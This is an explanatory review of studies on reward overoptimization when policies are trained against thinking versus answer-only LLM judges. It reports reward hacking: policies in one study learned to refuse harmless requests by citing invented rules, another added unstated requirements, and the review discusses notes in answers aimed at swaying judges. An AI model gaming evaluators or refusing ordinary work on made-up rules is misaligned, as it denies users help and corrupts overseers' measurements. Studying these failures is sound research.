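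*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) tested part of this by showing judges answers with the reasoning behind them. Weak judges often accepted wrong answers accompanied by fluent reasoning. Strong judges could use the reasoning as evidence to some extent, but reasoning that merely looked good misled them too. These experiments varied the reasoning supplied with the answer, not the judge's own, so they show that a policy can persuade judges, but not that giving judges a larger thinking budget makes them easier to persuade.

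Laddha and colleagues come closer to testing that. They instructed five judges to adopt six attitudes, such as strict or lenient, and measured how far accuracy varied between them. For Phi-4-mini, a small model, the range was 1.1 points with quick verdicts and 11.7 with long reasoning. Two other judges became slightly more sensitive, and the remaining two became less sensitive, with one range falling from 10.5 points to 6.2. Long reasoning therefore doesn't make every judge more suggestible. The pressure here also came from the judge's instructions, which a policy can't edit.

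Notes to the evaluator inside an answer rarely sway the best current judges. When Subramanian added one to the worse answer in each pair, it reversed 2.3% of GPT-5.6's correct verdicts without reasoning and 1.1% with it. However, the judges had instructions to ignore claims about grading, and the notes were fixed in advance, while a policy in training can try many thousands of variations and keep whatever works. Liu and colleagues found that, with enough training against thinking judges, an 8-billion-parameter policy learned patterns that also fooled stronger judges.

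It isn't obvious whether to call this adversarial or extremal. The policy doesn't need to understand the evaluator or intend to deceive it. As Wahi points out, optimization can concentrate on an evaluator's weakness just by keeping whatever scores well.

### Unfamiliar answers

Developers often train a judge on a fixed collection of answers, sometimes along with a stronger judge's written reasoning to imitate. Optimization then makes the policy's answers less like those in the collection. The judge may keep working through the same checks on answers with faults that those checks don't cover.

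Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model's accuracy on other models' answers can be misleading. They trained five scalar reward models on different mixtures of answers from the starting policy and answers from an outside dataset. The one trained only on outside answers ranked 76.2% of outside pairs correctly, but only 58.7% of pairs from the policy. The one trained only on the policy's answers ranked 63.0% of outside pairs and 66.0% of policy pairs correctly. Reward models that did well on outside answers but badly on the policy's own worked poorly for training the policy and tended to cause reward hacking.

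A judge that reasons from general knowledge might handle new kinds of answer better than a scalar model does. But distance from the training data doesn't by itself determine whether an evaluator is accurate. Wahi notes that a policy can move far in directions where its evaluator remains accurate, or find a serious error very close to where it started.

### Slow learning can look like a delay

A judge that teaches the policy more slowly can postpone the peak in training steps without moving it in KL distance. Razin and colleagues relate learning speed to *reward variance*, which measures how widely an evaluator's rewards differ among the answers a policy gives to the same prompt. With everything else fixed, they prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a set amount is at least proportional to

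(reward variance)^(−1/3).

Cutting the variance to an eighth doubles this minimum time. The result holds for both gold and proxy reward, however accurate the evaluator is. If an evaluator ranks every answer correctly but gives them nearly equal scores, the policy has little to learn from.

To test this, they squeezed their gold reward model's scores together without changing their order, which produced a perfectly accurate evaluator with a reward variance of 0.11. The five ordinary reward models ranged from 0.31 to 0.63. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy against each one. Over six passes through the prompts, gold reward rose much more slowly under the perfectly accurate evaluator than under less accurate ones. After the first pass, the gain in gold reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance. It correlated negatively with accuracy, partly because the comparison included the squeezed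 evaluator, which was built to be accurate but slow to train against.

Thinking could change reward variance in either direction. It might separate two answers that a quick judge would mark the same. But once a judge has written that an answer deserves a 7, it may put nearly all its probability on 7, and the expected score then loses the fine distinctions that made it useful as a reward. Coarse marks can cause many ties. When Subramanian's judges marked 16 answers to a prompt on a scale of 1 to 6, an average of 10 to 15 shared the top mark. On a scale of 1 to 100, only 2 to 4 did. Randomness between traces also adds variance to the rewards, but that variance carries no information about the answers.

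If the early rise in gold reward also takes longer, that suggests the judge is only slowing training. Accurate evaluators do have an advantage in KL distance, since Razin and colleagues found that policies trained with them usually reached a given gold reward at a smaller distance.

### What each account predicts

The accounts make different predictions for the fitted curve:

| Main effect of thinking | α | β | Peak |
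|---|---|---|---|
| Less random error | Rises, up to a limit | Same | Somewhat later and higher |
| Checks content instead of surface cues | Same or higher | Lower | Later and higher |
| Leaves shared blind spots in place | Same | Same | Unchanged |
| Makes the judge easier to persuade | Same or higher | Higher | Earlier, unless α rises in proportion |
| Works only on familiar answers | Higher | Higher | May be higher without being later |
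| Narrows the spread of rewards | Same | Same | Same KL distance, more steps |

In both of Gao and colleagues' formulas, the KL distance at which the peak occurs depends only on the ratio of α to β, so thinking delays overoptimization only if it raises that ratio. A judge that catches more factual errors but is misled more often by clever arguments could raise both coefficients in the same proportion. The policy would then reach a higher peak at the same distance.

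The benchmark results support the content-checking account for correctness and the blind-spot account for things like tone and fake citations. Which matters more in training depends on which kind of exploit the policy finds first. If it finds an adversarial one, gold reward may not fit either formula. Gold reward could follow a smooth curve for hundreds of steps and then drop suddenly when the policy finds a phrase that wins nearly every comparison. Values of α and β fitted to the earlier steps would not predict that drop.

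## What happened when one study varied how long the judge reasoned?

Liu and colleagues came closest to testing this directly. They built judges that reasoned for short, medium and long lengths, trained policies against each one and tracked the gold reward. Policies trained against judges that reasoned longer earned higher gold reward and overoptimized less. But the policies with the highest gold reward had learned to refuse ordinary requests and to get the gold judge to rate those refusals as correct.

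### Judges that copy a stronger judge

The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights that reasons before it answers. It marked each answer from 0 to 9. Liu and colleagues chose it partly because its reasoning is visible, so smaller judges could learn from the reasoning as well as the marks. The smaller judges were all Qwen3 models, made by the Chinese company Alibaba. The researchers avoided using a Qwen3 model as the gold judge in case it favoured other Qwen3 models.

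The researchers instructed the judge to mark answers first on how precisely they carried out the request, then on qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy. After policies in preliminary runs wrote answers crafted to win high marks, the researchers added a rule to treat any such answer as very poor.

For training data, the researchers had the gold judge mark about 164,000 answers to prompts from Tulu 3, a public collection. The answers came from a fixed pool of existing language models, so no judge was trained on the kind of answer a policy produces late in training. Razin and colleagues had found that this kind of training data can make an evaluator look better than it turns out to be.

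The answer-only judges had 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters and learned to output the gold judge's mark directly. The thinking judges had 1.7, 4 and 8 billion, because larger ones cost too much to train and run. They went through two stages. The first was *trace distillation*, in which a judge learns to imitate a stronger judge's written reasoning as well as its marks. The second was reinforcement learning, with a reward of

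1 − (judge's mark − gold mark)² / 81

for each verdict, or −1 if the judge gave no valid mark. Missing by one mark costs about 0.01, and missing by three costs 0.11. This second stage mostly repaired formatting. After distillation, 5% to 10% of the judges' outputs were malformed, for example because the judge never stopped writing, and reinforcement learning cut that to under 1%. So these judges had learned most of their judging from the gold judge's traces.

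Three policies were then trained against the judges: Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. Their prompts came from the same collection, but the judges had not been trained on them. During training, the training judge and the gold judge both scored each policy's answers to 1,000 further prompts, which produced the proxy and gold curves. With a thinking judge, a run of 1,200 steps took about five days on 64 GPUs, half of which only ran the judge.

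### Agreement before any policy training

Liu and colleagues first measured static agreement on 738 marked answers, using a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha. Multiplied by 100, it is

100 × (1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

For marks on a scale, disagreement is the squared difference between two marks. An agreement of 100 means the marks were identical, and 0 means they agreed no better than chance. An agreement of 88 therefore means that the squared differences were 12% as large as chance would produce, not that 88% of the marks matched.

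Before any fine-tuning, the larger Qwen3 models did clearly better with thinking switched on. The 4-billion-parameter model's score rose from 44.0 to 53.1, and the 14-billion-parameter model's rose from 41.7 to 53.9. The smallest model barely agreed with the gold judge in either mode, and it often skipped its reasoning even with thinking on.

Fine-tuning raised every judge's agreement with the gold judge above 83 and nearly closed the gap between answer-only and thinking judges. The answer-only judges with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters reached 87.0, 87.8 and 87.8, while the thinking judges with 4 and 8 billion reached 85.9 and 89.3. At 4 billion parameters, the answer-only judge therefore scored slightly higher than the thinking judge. A developer choosing between those two on static agreement would have picked the answer-only judge, which also needs far less compute.

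### Every policy exploited the answer-only judges

All twelve pairings of four answer-only judges with three policies ended in severe overoptimization. Most of the policies eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from their training judge, while their scores from the gold judge fell.

Larger judges generally delayed the fall and raised the peak, as Gao and colleagues had found for scalar reward models. Agreement on the static test set would hardly have predicted this, since it rose by less than a point between 4 and 14 billion parameters. The extra parameters seem to have helped mainly on answers unlike those in the test set.

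The researchers also tried holding the policy close to its starting point. They trained Llama-3.1-8B against the largest answer-only judge with four KL penalties, the strongest of which was a hundred times the weakest. Gold reward fell in a similar way under all four.

### Gold reward kept rising under the larger thinking judges

Policies trained against the thinking judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters also ended up with nearly perfect scores from those judges. This time the gold reward rose too, and it was still high when training stopped.

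Gold reward climbed slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000, then rose sharply. This late acceleration doesn't fit either of Gao and colleagues' formulas, in which a policy gains less and less from each further unit of distance. Liu and colleagues infer that the policies discovered an effective strategy after a long search. Gold reward would normally drop suddenly when a policy finds a trick its judge can't detect, but here the trick also worked on the gold judge, so gold reward rose.

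Under the smallest thinking judge, with 1.7 billion parameters, gold reward did eventually fall, though it peaked higher and fell less severely than under the answer-only judge of the same size. This is the only size at which both kinds of judge produced a visible peak, so it could have given a clean measurement of delay, but the researchers compare the heights of the two peaks and not their positions. Even a later peak might only have reflected the slower learning under this thinking judge.

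A smaller experiment used two 8-billion-parameter judges that compare two answers instead of scoring one. The thinking judge picked the gold judge's preferred answer 94.8% of the time, compared with 90.0% for the answer-only judge. The researchers trained one policy against each and had the gold judge compare its answers with GPT-4o's. The policy trained with the thinking judge did very well, while the one trained with the answer-only judge was severely overoptimized. The researchers did not repeat this with other policies because of the cost of pairwise training.

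### Three levels of effort

All the thinking judges so far had learned from traces that the gold judge generated at its highest reasoning setting. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI trained the gold model to recognize a keyword in its instructions that sets its reasoning to low, medium or high, and a higher setting makes its reasoning longer on average.

Liu and colleagues used these settings to vary the thinking budget. They had the gold judge mark the training answers again at low and medium effort, and kept only the examples where its mark matched the one it gave at high effort. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter judge on each set of traces, and each judge learned to match the traces in length as well as content.

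| Effort | Average reasoning, in tokens | Agreement with gold | Training examples | Gold reward of the policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 79.9 | 125,000 | More severe overoptimization than at medium effort |
| Medium | 200 | 86.0 | 165,000 | Higher than at low effort, especially for Qwen2.5-7B |
| High | 982 | 89.3 | 164,000 | Highest on average |

The judges ranked as one would expect if thinking protects against overoptimization. The low-effort judge was the easiest to exploit, and policies trained with it reached high proxy rewards sooner. Policies trained with the medium-effort judge were better by the gold standard, and those trained with the high-effort judge were the best.

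The amount of reasoning matters too. Each increase in the table multiplies it by nearly five. The first increase adds 6.1 points of agreement and the second adds 3.4, so a developer looking only at agreement might stop at 200 tokens. But the second increase still brought a clear improvement in policy training. It also took much more compute, since a judge that writes 982 tokens per verdict produces at least a million tokens of reasoning for every training step.

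The table leaves out the answer-only judge of the same size, which used no reasoning tokens and had an agreement of 87.8, higher than the low-effort and medium-effort judges. Static agreement therefore didn't rise steadily with thinking. It dropped by about eight points when the judge wrote a few words first, and passed 87.8 only somewhere between 200 and 982 tokens.

The low-effort setting may have produced almost no reasoning. *BiasTrace* (2026) measured the same gold model's reasoning on questions that test for social bias. At low effort, the average trace was 24 tokens but the median was zero, so at least half of the answers came with no reasoning. If the gold judge behaved similarly when marking answers, the low-effort judge learned from a mixture of empty and short traces. Few verdicts would then have had traces near the 43-token average, and the comparison between low and medium effort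 would partly be between no reasoning and some reasoning.

The effort comparison also can't show directly that more thinking delays a peak. Liu and colleagues plot gold reward over training and report how high it got and how far it fell, but they don't give peak positions or fit a curve to the results.

### Thinking without the gold judge's traces

Three control experiments show that something besides the amount of reasoning was at work.

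In the most important one, the researchers skipped trace distillation and trained thinking judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters by reinforcement learning alone, so the judges learned from the gold judge's marks but never saw its reasoning. Policies exploited these judges just as they had exploited the answer-only judges, and gold reward fell. At 4 billion parameters, the thinking judges had nearly the same agreement with distillation (85.9) as without it (85.1), but gold reward kept rising only under the distilled judge and collapsed under the other.

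A second control used Qwen3-4B as a thinking judge without any fine-tuning. The scores it gave the policies rose quickly, but the policies improved only a little by the gold standard.

The third control gave an answer-only judge some of the gold judge's knowledge as marking criteria. The gold judge wrote a list of criteria for each prompt, and the 14-billion-parameter answer-only judge received the list both during training and when marking the policies. Agreement rose from 87.8 to 89.7, the highest of any judge in the study that marked single answers, but all three policies still overoptimized against this judge. However, the gold judge wrote the criteria from the prompt alone, while a reasoning trace deals with the particular answer being marked, so the criteria were at best a partial substitute for a trace.

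Sorting the fine-tuned judges by agreement shows how little that number had to do with the outcome:

| Judge | Agreement with gold | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-only, 14B, with criteria | 89.7 | Fell |
| Thinking, 8B, distilled | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| Answer-only, 8B and 14B | 87.8 | Fell |
| Answer-only, 4B | 87.0 | Fell |
| Thinking, 8B, not distilled | 86.0 | Fell |
| Thinking, 4B, distilled | 85.9 | Kept rising |
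| Thinking, 1.7B, distilled | 85.5 | Fell, but less severely |
| Thinking, 4B, not distilled | 85.1 | Fell |
| Answer-only, 1.7B | 83.5 | Fell |

The 14-billion-parameter answer-only judge agreed with the gold judge more than the distilled 4-billion-parameter thinking judge did (87.8 versus 85.9), but policies still exploited the larger judge. Gold reward kept rising only with judges that had learned from the gold judge's traces.

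Gao and colleagues suggested that two reward models with equal error on held-out data might be equally robust, regardless of how they reached that error. These judges are a strong counterexample, at least if robustness means a high score from the gold judge.

### The policies had learned to fool the gold judge

Liu and colleagues then read the successful policies' answers. The Llama-3.1-8B policy trained against the 4-billion-parameter thinking judge had learned to refuse harmless requests by citing a rule it had made up, and it added a statement that refusing was the right response. The 100 answers the researchers inspected all used this strategy. The gold judge treated the invented rule as real and gave the refusals high marks.

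The gold judge had explicit instructions to look for answers written to win a high mark, and OpenAI had trained the model to resist this kind of manipulation. The researchers rewrote the judge's prompt several times, including versions aimed at this particular pattern, but the judge still failed to catch it.

The trick also worked on a different judge. In the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judged each model's answers against those of a baseline model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which scores 50% by definition. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on the creative writing questions, close to the 92.4% scored by OpenAI's o3, then one of the strongest models available. On a set of harder technical questions, the policy scored only 39.1%. The policy trained with pairwise verdicts scored 90.8% on the creative writing questions and 86.2% on the technical ones. It had learned a related trick, adding requirements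 that the user never stated and that its own answer met. The two policies that started from Qwen models scored much lower on this benchmark, so the trick didn't always work on the new judge.

These judges date from 2025, and a current judge might not be fooled by the refusals. The gold curves would still be unreliable, because they are based on the scores gpt-oss-120b gave at the time.

A person who asked for an essay and received a refusal would not call it an improvement. So for at least part of training, gold reward rose while the answers became useless, which is overoptimization in practice even if it doesn't meet the formal definition. If people had scored the answers instead, the curves for the thinking judges would probably have had a peak. The jump between steps 700 and 1,000 is the obvious place to look for that peak, but the researchers don't report how common refusals were at each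 stage.

The slow rise before the jump may be the most useful part of the experiment. If the policies were still answering requests properly then, their higher gold reward would be evidence that thinking judges resist overoptimization for longer. Someone would have to read the answers from that period to find out.

### Why distillation might have mattered

Liu and colleagues suggest that the traces gave the judges more detailed supervision than marks alone. A judge can learn from a mark of 4 that something is wrong with the boiled-egg answer, and from the trace that the claim about brown eggs is false and most of the text is padding. After learning from many such traces, a judge may know better what to check in an answer it hasn't seen before.

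A less flattering explanation is that a judge trained to copy the gold judge's reasoning may also copy its blind spots. A policy optimized against such a judge will tend to find answers that both judges overrate, which raises gold reward. An answer-only judge has learned only the gold judge's scores, so its weaknesses are more likely to be its own. When a policy exploits those weaknesses, gold reward falls because the gold judge doesn't share them. If so, the gold curve measures how closely the training judge matches the gold judge on strange answers, not how well it resists exploitation.

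The two explanations are compatible, because a faithful copy would reproduce the gold judge's good checks along with its bad ones. The refusals are direct evidence for the second explanation, that the judge copied bad checks, but nothing in the study isolates the first. GPT-4.1 was also fooled by the refusals on Arena-Hard-V2, so the weakness wasn't unique to one model, and a judge could perhaps have acquired it without copying another model. But policies trained with the undistilled thinking judges learned other exploits, which the gold judge marked down.

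Copying could also explain the result of the effort comparison. The gold judge scored the policies at high effort, and the high-effort judge was trained on traces the gold judge wrote at that same setting. The other two judges were trained on shorter traces that the gold judge wrote under different instructions. Moving from low to high effort therefore let the judge reason for longer and also made it a closer copy of the gold judge.

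### What else changed with the thinking budget

Each of the three effort levels is a separately trained judge, so the weights changed along with the reasoning budget. A developer therefore can't use this comparison to decide whether to raise the reasoning limit on an existing judge.

The judges also trained on very different amounts of reasoning. Multiplying the number of training examples by the average trace length gives roughly 5 million tokens for the low-effort judge, 33 million for the medium-effort judge and 161 million for the high-effort judge. The high-effort judge therefore trained on about thirty times as much of the gold judge's reasoning as the low-effort judge. Some of its advantage may have come from this extra training data, and it might have kept some of that advantage even if forced to answer briefly.

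Liu and colleagues kept only examples that the gold judge marked the same way regardless of effort. This made the comparison fairer because no judge learned from marks that more reasoning would have changed. But it was also less fair in that the filter probably removed the hard cases. The low-effort judge had about a quarter fewer examples than the high-effort judge, and the missing ones were likely those where careful reading helps.

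Agreement also varied, from 79.9 to 89.3. It predicted the outcome poorly across all the judges in the study, but among the three effort levels it rose in the same order as gold reward, so it could account for some of the difference. A judge trained on low-effort traces might have performed much better if its agreement had reached 89.

All the curves are plotted against training steps, and policies trained with the low-effort judge changed faster, so some of their extra overoptimization may come from having been optimized further by a given step. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small policies on school arithmetic against judges that grade solutions as correct or incorrect. In the first stage of those experiments, the effect of policy size on how quickly a policy fooled its judge depended on whether Wang measured in steps or KL distance. Other differences appeared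 on both measures. For example, one policy reached a set level of exploitation 2.6 times sooner than another in steps and about 2.3 times sooner in KL distance. The effort comparison has no KL records, so we can't tell which of these cases it resembles.

Liu and colleagues don't compare the policies at equal proxy reward, which would be a partial check because all three judges had learned to imitate the same gold judge's marks.

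The study also reports only one curve for each pairing of judge and policy, with no repeats from different random seeds. The contrast between answer-only and distilled thinking judges is large and appears with all three policies, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The difference between low and medium effort is less certain because it was most pronounced for one policy. A policy that finds a strategy by luck at step 800 in one run might also find it at step 500 in another, or never.

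The study compared reasoning effort only among judges that had learned from the gold judge's traces. Raychev and colleagues trained their thinking judges without trace distillation and got the opposite result in creative writing.

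## Why did thinking judges do worse in another study?

Raychev and colleagues trained policies to write short stories, using thinking and answer-only judges of five sizes. The thinking judges agreed with the gold judge more often at every size. But the policies trained with them usually earned lower gold reward, and they lost more of it after the peak.

Liu and colleagues had found nearly the opposite. The two groups trained their thinking judges differently and used different kinds of gold judge, and either difference could explain the conflicting results.

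### A gold judge trained on Reddit votes

The training data came from LitBench, a collection of paired human-written stories that answer the same prompt on Reddit. The story with more votes counts as the better one. Raychev and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 21,000 of these pairs to name the better story without reasoning first. On another 1,000 pairs, it chose the story with more votes 79% of the time. They used this model as the gold judge because gold comparisons by a thinking model would have taken too much compute.

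The gold judge then relabelled about 21,800 pairs of human-written stories, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 judges, with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, on its verdicts. The answer-only judges learned to output the gold judge's verdict directly. The thinking judges learned by reinforcement learning, writing eight reasoning traces with verdicts for each pair. Training reinforced the traces that ended in the gold judge's verdict, whether or not the reasoning was sound.

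The researchers also meant to give a thinking judge a bonus for judging a pair correctly in both orders, but the bonus had almost no effect. It multiplied the rewards for correct judgments in a group of eight by the same factor, and the algorithm cancelled that factor when it rescaled each group's rewards to a standard spread.

The policies were Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 8B, trained with online DPO, in which the judge always compares new stories from the current policy. Ordinary DPO reuses a fixed set of pairs.

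The main runs lasted about 460 steps, with 192 prompts per step. Every ten steps, the researchers collected stories for a fixed set of prompts and had the gold judge compare them in pairs to compute Elo ratings.

### Higher agreement, lower gold reward

Reinforcement learning raised the 4B thinking judge's agreement with the gold judge from 60.0% to 83.2%. At all five sizes, the trained thinking judge agreed with the gold judge more often than the trained answer-only judge did.

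The researchers then compared the two kinds of judge in eight settings with matched policy and judge sizes. In the table, a positive gap means the policy trained with the answer-only judge reached the higher gold peak.

| Policy | Judge | Gap in peak gold Elo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
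| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

Answer-only judges gave the higher peak in seven of the eight settings. The mean gap was 126 points, at which the higher-rated policy should win about 67% of comparisons. The average of each run's five best snapshots was also higher with answer-only judges in the same seven settings, and the mean gap was 107 points.

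Five of the eight intervals exclude zero. The intervals were computed by resampling the recorded comparisons, so they don't show how much a second training run would differ from the first. There was only one run for each combination of policy and judge. Four of the eight settings used a 4B judge, so if the 4B thinking judge happened to train badly, it would make thinking look worse in all four. That can't explain the clear gaps with the 1.7B and 14B judges.

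A larger judge helped more than a change of format. Raychev and colleagues fitted a simple formula to all 16 runs and estimated that doubling the judge's size added about 136 points to the average of the five best snapshots for answer-only judges and about 116 for thinking judges. The formula has six coefficients for 16 runs, so it is only a summary of the data. The increase also wasn't steady for thinking judges, since the 4B policy reached a gold peak of 1,507 with the 8B thinking judge but 1,451 with the 14B one.

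### Earlier peaks with small thinking judges

Under the 4B thinking judge, gold reward peaked near step 130 for the 8B policy and near step 320 for the 4B policy. The two smaller policies peaked near the end of their runs. Under the 4B answer-only judge, the 8B policy peaked at step 450 and the 4B policy at step 420. Some of these ratings were computed separately, and the peaks are hard to locate exactly, but neither problem is likely to account for the 8B policy's difference of about 320 steps.

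This is direct evidence against the claim that thinking delays overoptimization. But in the runs with published peak steps, thinking made the policy peak earlier only when the policy was at least as large as the judge. The 4B policy peaked at step 460, the last snapshot, under both 8B judges. Under the 14B judges, it peaked at step 430 with the answer-only judge and 440 with the thinking one.

The 4B policy trained with the 4B thinking judge clearly overoptimized. Between steps 320 and 460, its proxy rating rose from 1,808 to 1,972 while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. That 302-point drop means the gold judge should prefer the earlier policy's story about 85% of the time.

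After the peak, Elo fell by an average of 130 points under thinking judges and 60 under the other judges. The drop was probably larger partly because Elo peaked earlier under thinking judges, which left more time for a decline.

Larger policies may find a thinking judge's weaknesses sooner. Gao and colleagues saw no such effect when they compared two policy sizes with scalar reward models, and the 8B policy didn't peak early under the answer-only judge either. The results of swapping the policy and judge sizes were consistent with this. With answer-only judges, an 8B policy and a 4B judge scored 1,645 points, against 1,513 for a 4B policy and an 8B judge, but with thinking judges the pair with the larger judge did better, by 1,488 to 1,402.

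A stronger policy might write stories that mislead the judge's reasoning, but Raychev and colleagues have no measurements that identify the mechanism. All of these positions are also measured in training steps, because the KL records are too poor to use, so a larger policy might have moved further from its starting point by step 130.

### Why a more accurate judge can train a worse policy

Higher static agreement with the gold judge didn't guarantee a better policy, even among thinking judges. Raychev and colleagues saved the 4B thinking judge every 50 steps during its training, as its agreement rose from 59.7% to 82.3%, and then used the saved versions to train policies. The version from step 250, with 79.2% agreement, produced a better policy than the version from step 300, with 82.3%.

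Both versions reasoned before their verdicts and learned by the same method, so neither format nor training method can explain the difference. This is only one comparison, and its policy runs were shorter than those in the main experiment, so it doesn't show that judges generally get worse after a certain amount of training. But a developer who kept the most accurate version would have chosen the wrong one here.

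Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) had found the same problem in earlier work on reward models, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They trained ten scalar reward models on preference data with different shares of the labels flipped, then used each model in turn as the gold standard and the other nine as proxies. The rank correlation between a proxy's accuracy and the gold reward of a policy optimized against that proxy was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning.

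Correlations of this size make accuracy useful for telling good reward models from bad ones, but much less useful for choosing between two good ones, because policies trained with similarly accurate models often ended up with quite different gold rewards. If evaluators made only random errors, accuracy would determine how much gold reward each unit of proxy reward brings. Wen and colleagues found clear exceptions in their best-of-n results and suspect other kinds of error caused them.

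The choice of test answers matters too. For reinforcement learning, the most informative tests compared very good answers with middling ones, probably because a trained policy mostly writes good answers. The static test for the story judges may be weak in this respect because it used pairs of human-written Reddit stories, which show little about how well a judge can rank two polished stories from the same policy.

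Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, also found that scores on existing benchmarks correlate only weakly with the quality of the resulting policies. They recommend many comparisons per evaluator, answers from a variety of models, and pairs that differ in correctness but in little else. When Wen and colleagues used five answers per prompt instead of two, the correlation for reinforcement learning rose only from 0.64 to 0.67. Kim and colleagues also warn against designing a benchmark purely to predict overoptimization, because it can then become worse at predicting other aspects of performance.

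Accuracy can fail to predict answer quality even when there is no separate evaluator. Ordinary DPO trains a policy directly on a fixed set of preferences, and the policy's probabilities imply a ranking of answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the accuracy of that ranking had little or no correlation with the quality of the policy's answers.

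The mathematics of DPO suggests one reason for these results. For a pair of stories, let Δ be how much more training has raised the log-probability of the story the gold judge prefers than that of the other story. If the training judge agrees with the gold judge, the loss is −log σ(bΔ), where σ is the logistic function and b is a constant that controls how closely the policy stays to its starting point. If the training judge picks the other story, the loss is −log σ(−bΔ). Raychev and colleagues show that the gradients of these two losses always differ by

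b∇Δ,

where ∇Δ is the direction in the policy's weights that increases Δ fastest. The effect of a wrong verdict therefore depends on the pair. Suppose two judges are each wrong on a fifth of all pairs. One makes scattered mistakes, which push the weights in many directions and partly cancel out. The other is wrong whenever a story opens with a dramatic line, so its mistakes all push the policy towards dramatic openings. Their static agreement is the same, but the second judge will do more damage.

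The judge also affects which pairs the policy learns from, because the researchers discarded a pair if the judge's verdicts in the two orders cancelled out. They did not measure how much either effect contributed to their results.

### How far to trust the gold ratings

The highest-rated stories had a flaw that anyone who read ten of them would notice immediately. In the setting with a 4B policy and a 4B judge, 94% of the stories from the best answer-only snapshot had the same opening line. They also repeated lines more often than stories from the best thinking snapshot. The gold judge compares two stories at a time, so it can't penalize a policy for using one opening for almost every prompt.

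To check the gold ratings, Raychev and colleagues used a different judge, Qwen3-235B, to compare the best stories from each kind of training on 40 prompts in each of two settings, one with 4B judges and one with 14B judges. It chose the answer-only policy's story 17 times in the 4B setting and 25 times in the 14B setting, or 42 of 80 overall (52.5%, with a 95% interval from 42% to 63%).

The researchers call this result inconclusive, and it can't show which kind of judge trained the better writer. But the answer-only policies won far fewer comparisons than their gold-rating leads of 135 and 269 points imply, which is about 60 of the 80, or 75%. Some of the shortfall could come from a preference for one position, since the new judge compared each pair in only one order. The new judge also had different instructions, which covered originality and coherence, among other qualities. Still, at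 least part of the answer-only advantage seems to depend on which judge is used.

No humans rated the policies' stories. The gold judge learned from votes on human-written stories, and its 79% agreement with those votes is weak evidence of how well it rates stories written by a model after hundreds of optimization steps.

### Did reasoning cause the difference?

Raychev and colleagues trained their thinking judges by reinforcement learning and their answer-only judges by imitation, so their study compares two training methods as well as two formats. They don't claim that thinking made the judges worse. Reinforcement learning may have produced judges that were accurate on human-written stories but unreliable on the policies' stories. Because it rewarded only the verdict, a judge could have learned reasoning that led to the right verdict on familiar stories but failed on unfamiliar ones.

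One of their other experiments does isolate thinking. They trained 4B policies with the same off-the-shelf Qwen3-4B judge, once with thinking on and once with it off. The gold peak was 542 with thinking and 476 without. After both judges were fine-tuned, the order reversed, with peaks of 803 for thinking and 961 for answer-only.

This suggests that the problem was how the thinking judge was trained, not thinking itself. The evidence is weak because each condition had only one run and gold ratings could change by more than 66 points between neighbouring snapshots. But a comparison of saved versions of the thinking judge fits the same explanation, since the last 50 steps of reinforcement learning made the judge more accurate but less useful for training.

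Creative writing may also be a poor task for thinking judges. Raychev and colleagues cite LitBench, which found that reasoning can make judgments of creative writing less accurate. That can't fully explain the reversal, because here the trained thinking judges were more accurate on human-written stories.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* cites an anonymous 2025 version of the work as evidence that more reasoning capacity doesn't necessarily make an evaluator more robust to overoptimization. The wording is cautious, but it treats the result as a limit of reasoning itself. According to the 2026 version, the experiments do not isolate the effect of reasoning.

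### Comparing the two studies

The experiments that favoured thinking judges differed from the story experiments in several ways:

| | Thinking judges did better | Answer-only judges did better |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Requests of many kinds | Short stories |
| Gold judge | gpt-oss-120b, thinking | Fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, answer-only |
| Training of thinking judges | Trace distillation, then reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning only |
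| Verdict | Mostly marks from 0 to 9 | Choice between two stories |
| Policy training | Reinforcement learning, up to 1,200 steps | Online DPO, about 460 steps |

The type of verdict, pairwise or single-answer, is probably not the main reason. *CE-RM* (2026), which introduces a judge that scores one answer at a time, cites pairwise comparison as one reason for the gap between judges' benchmark scores and their value in training. But when Liu and colleagues trained policies with pairwise judges, the thinking judge still did much better than the answer-only one.

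The amount of optimization may explain why the answer-only judges held up so well on stories. The story policies wrote about 180,000 stories in a run, while a full run by Liu and colleagues could involve more than a million answers. In a separate test with an answer-only judge, Raychev and colleagues lowered the constant that keeps the policy near its starting point, and peak gold reward rose from about 360 to 1,122. So the story policies may have stopped before the steep decline that answer-only judges produced in the longer runs. But this can't explain why thinking judges did worse than answer-only judges over the same number of steps.

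### Candidate explanation: the missing traces

The thinking judges in the story experiments were trained only on the gold judge's verdicts, not on its reasoning. Liu and colleagues had also tested thinking judges without that reasoning, training them by reinforcement learning alone, and those judges didn't prevent overoptimization either.

Raychev and colleagues tried a form of trace distillation on a 4B judge, but it reached only 64.7% agreement with the gold judge, compared with 83.2% from reinforcement learning, so they didn't use it for the main experiments. But the traces came from Qwen3-32B in thinking mode. The gold judge was a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-32B that gave verdicts without reasoning, so it had no traces to copy. A judge that imitated Qwen3-32B's reasoning would have learned to evaluate stories as that model did, not necessarily as the gold judge did.

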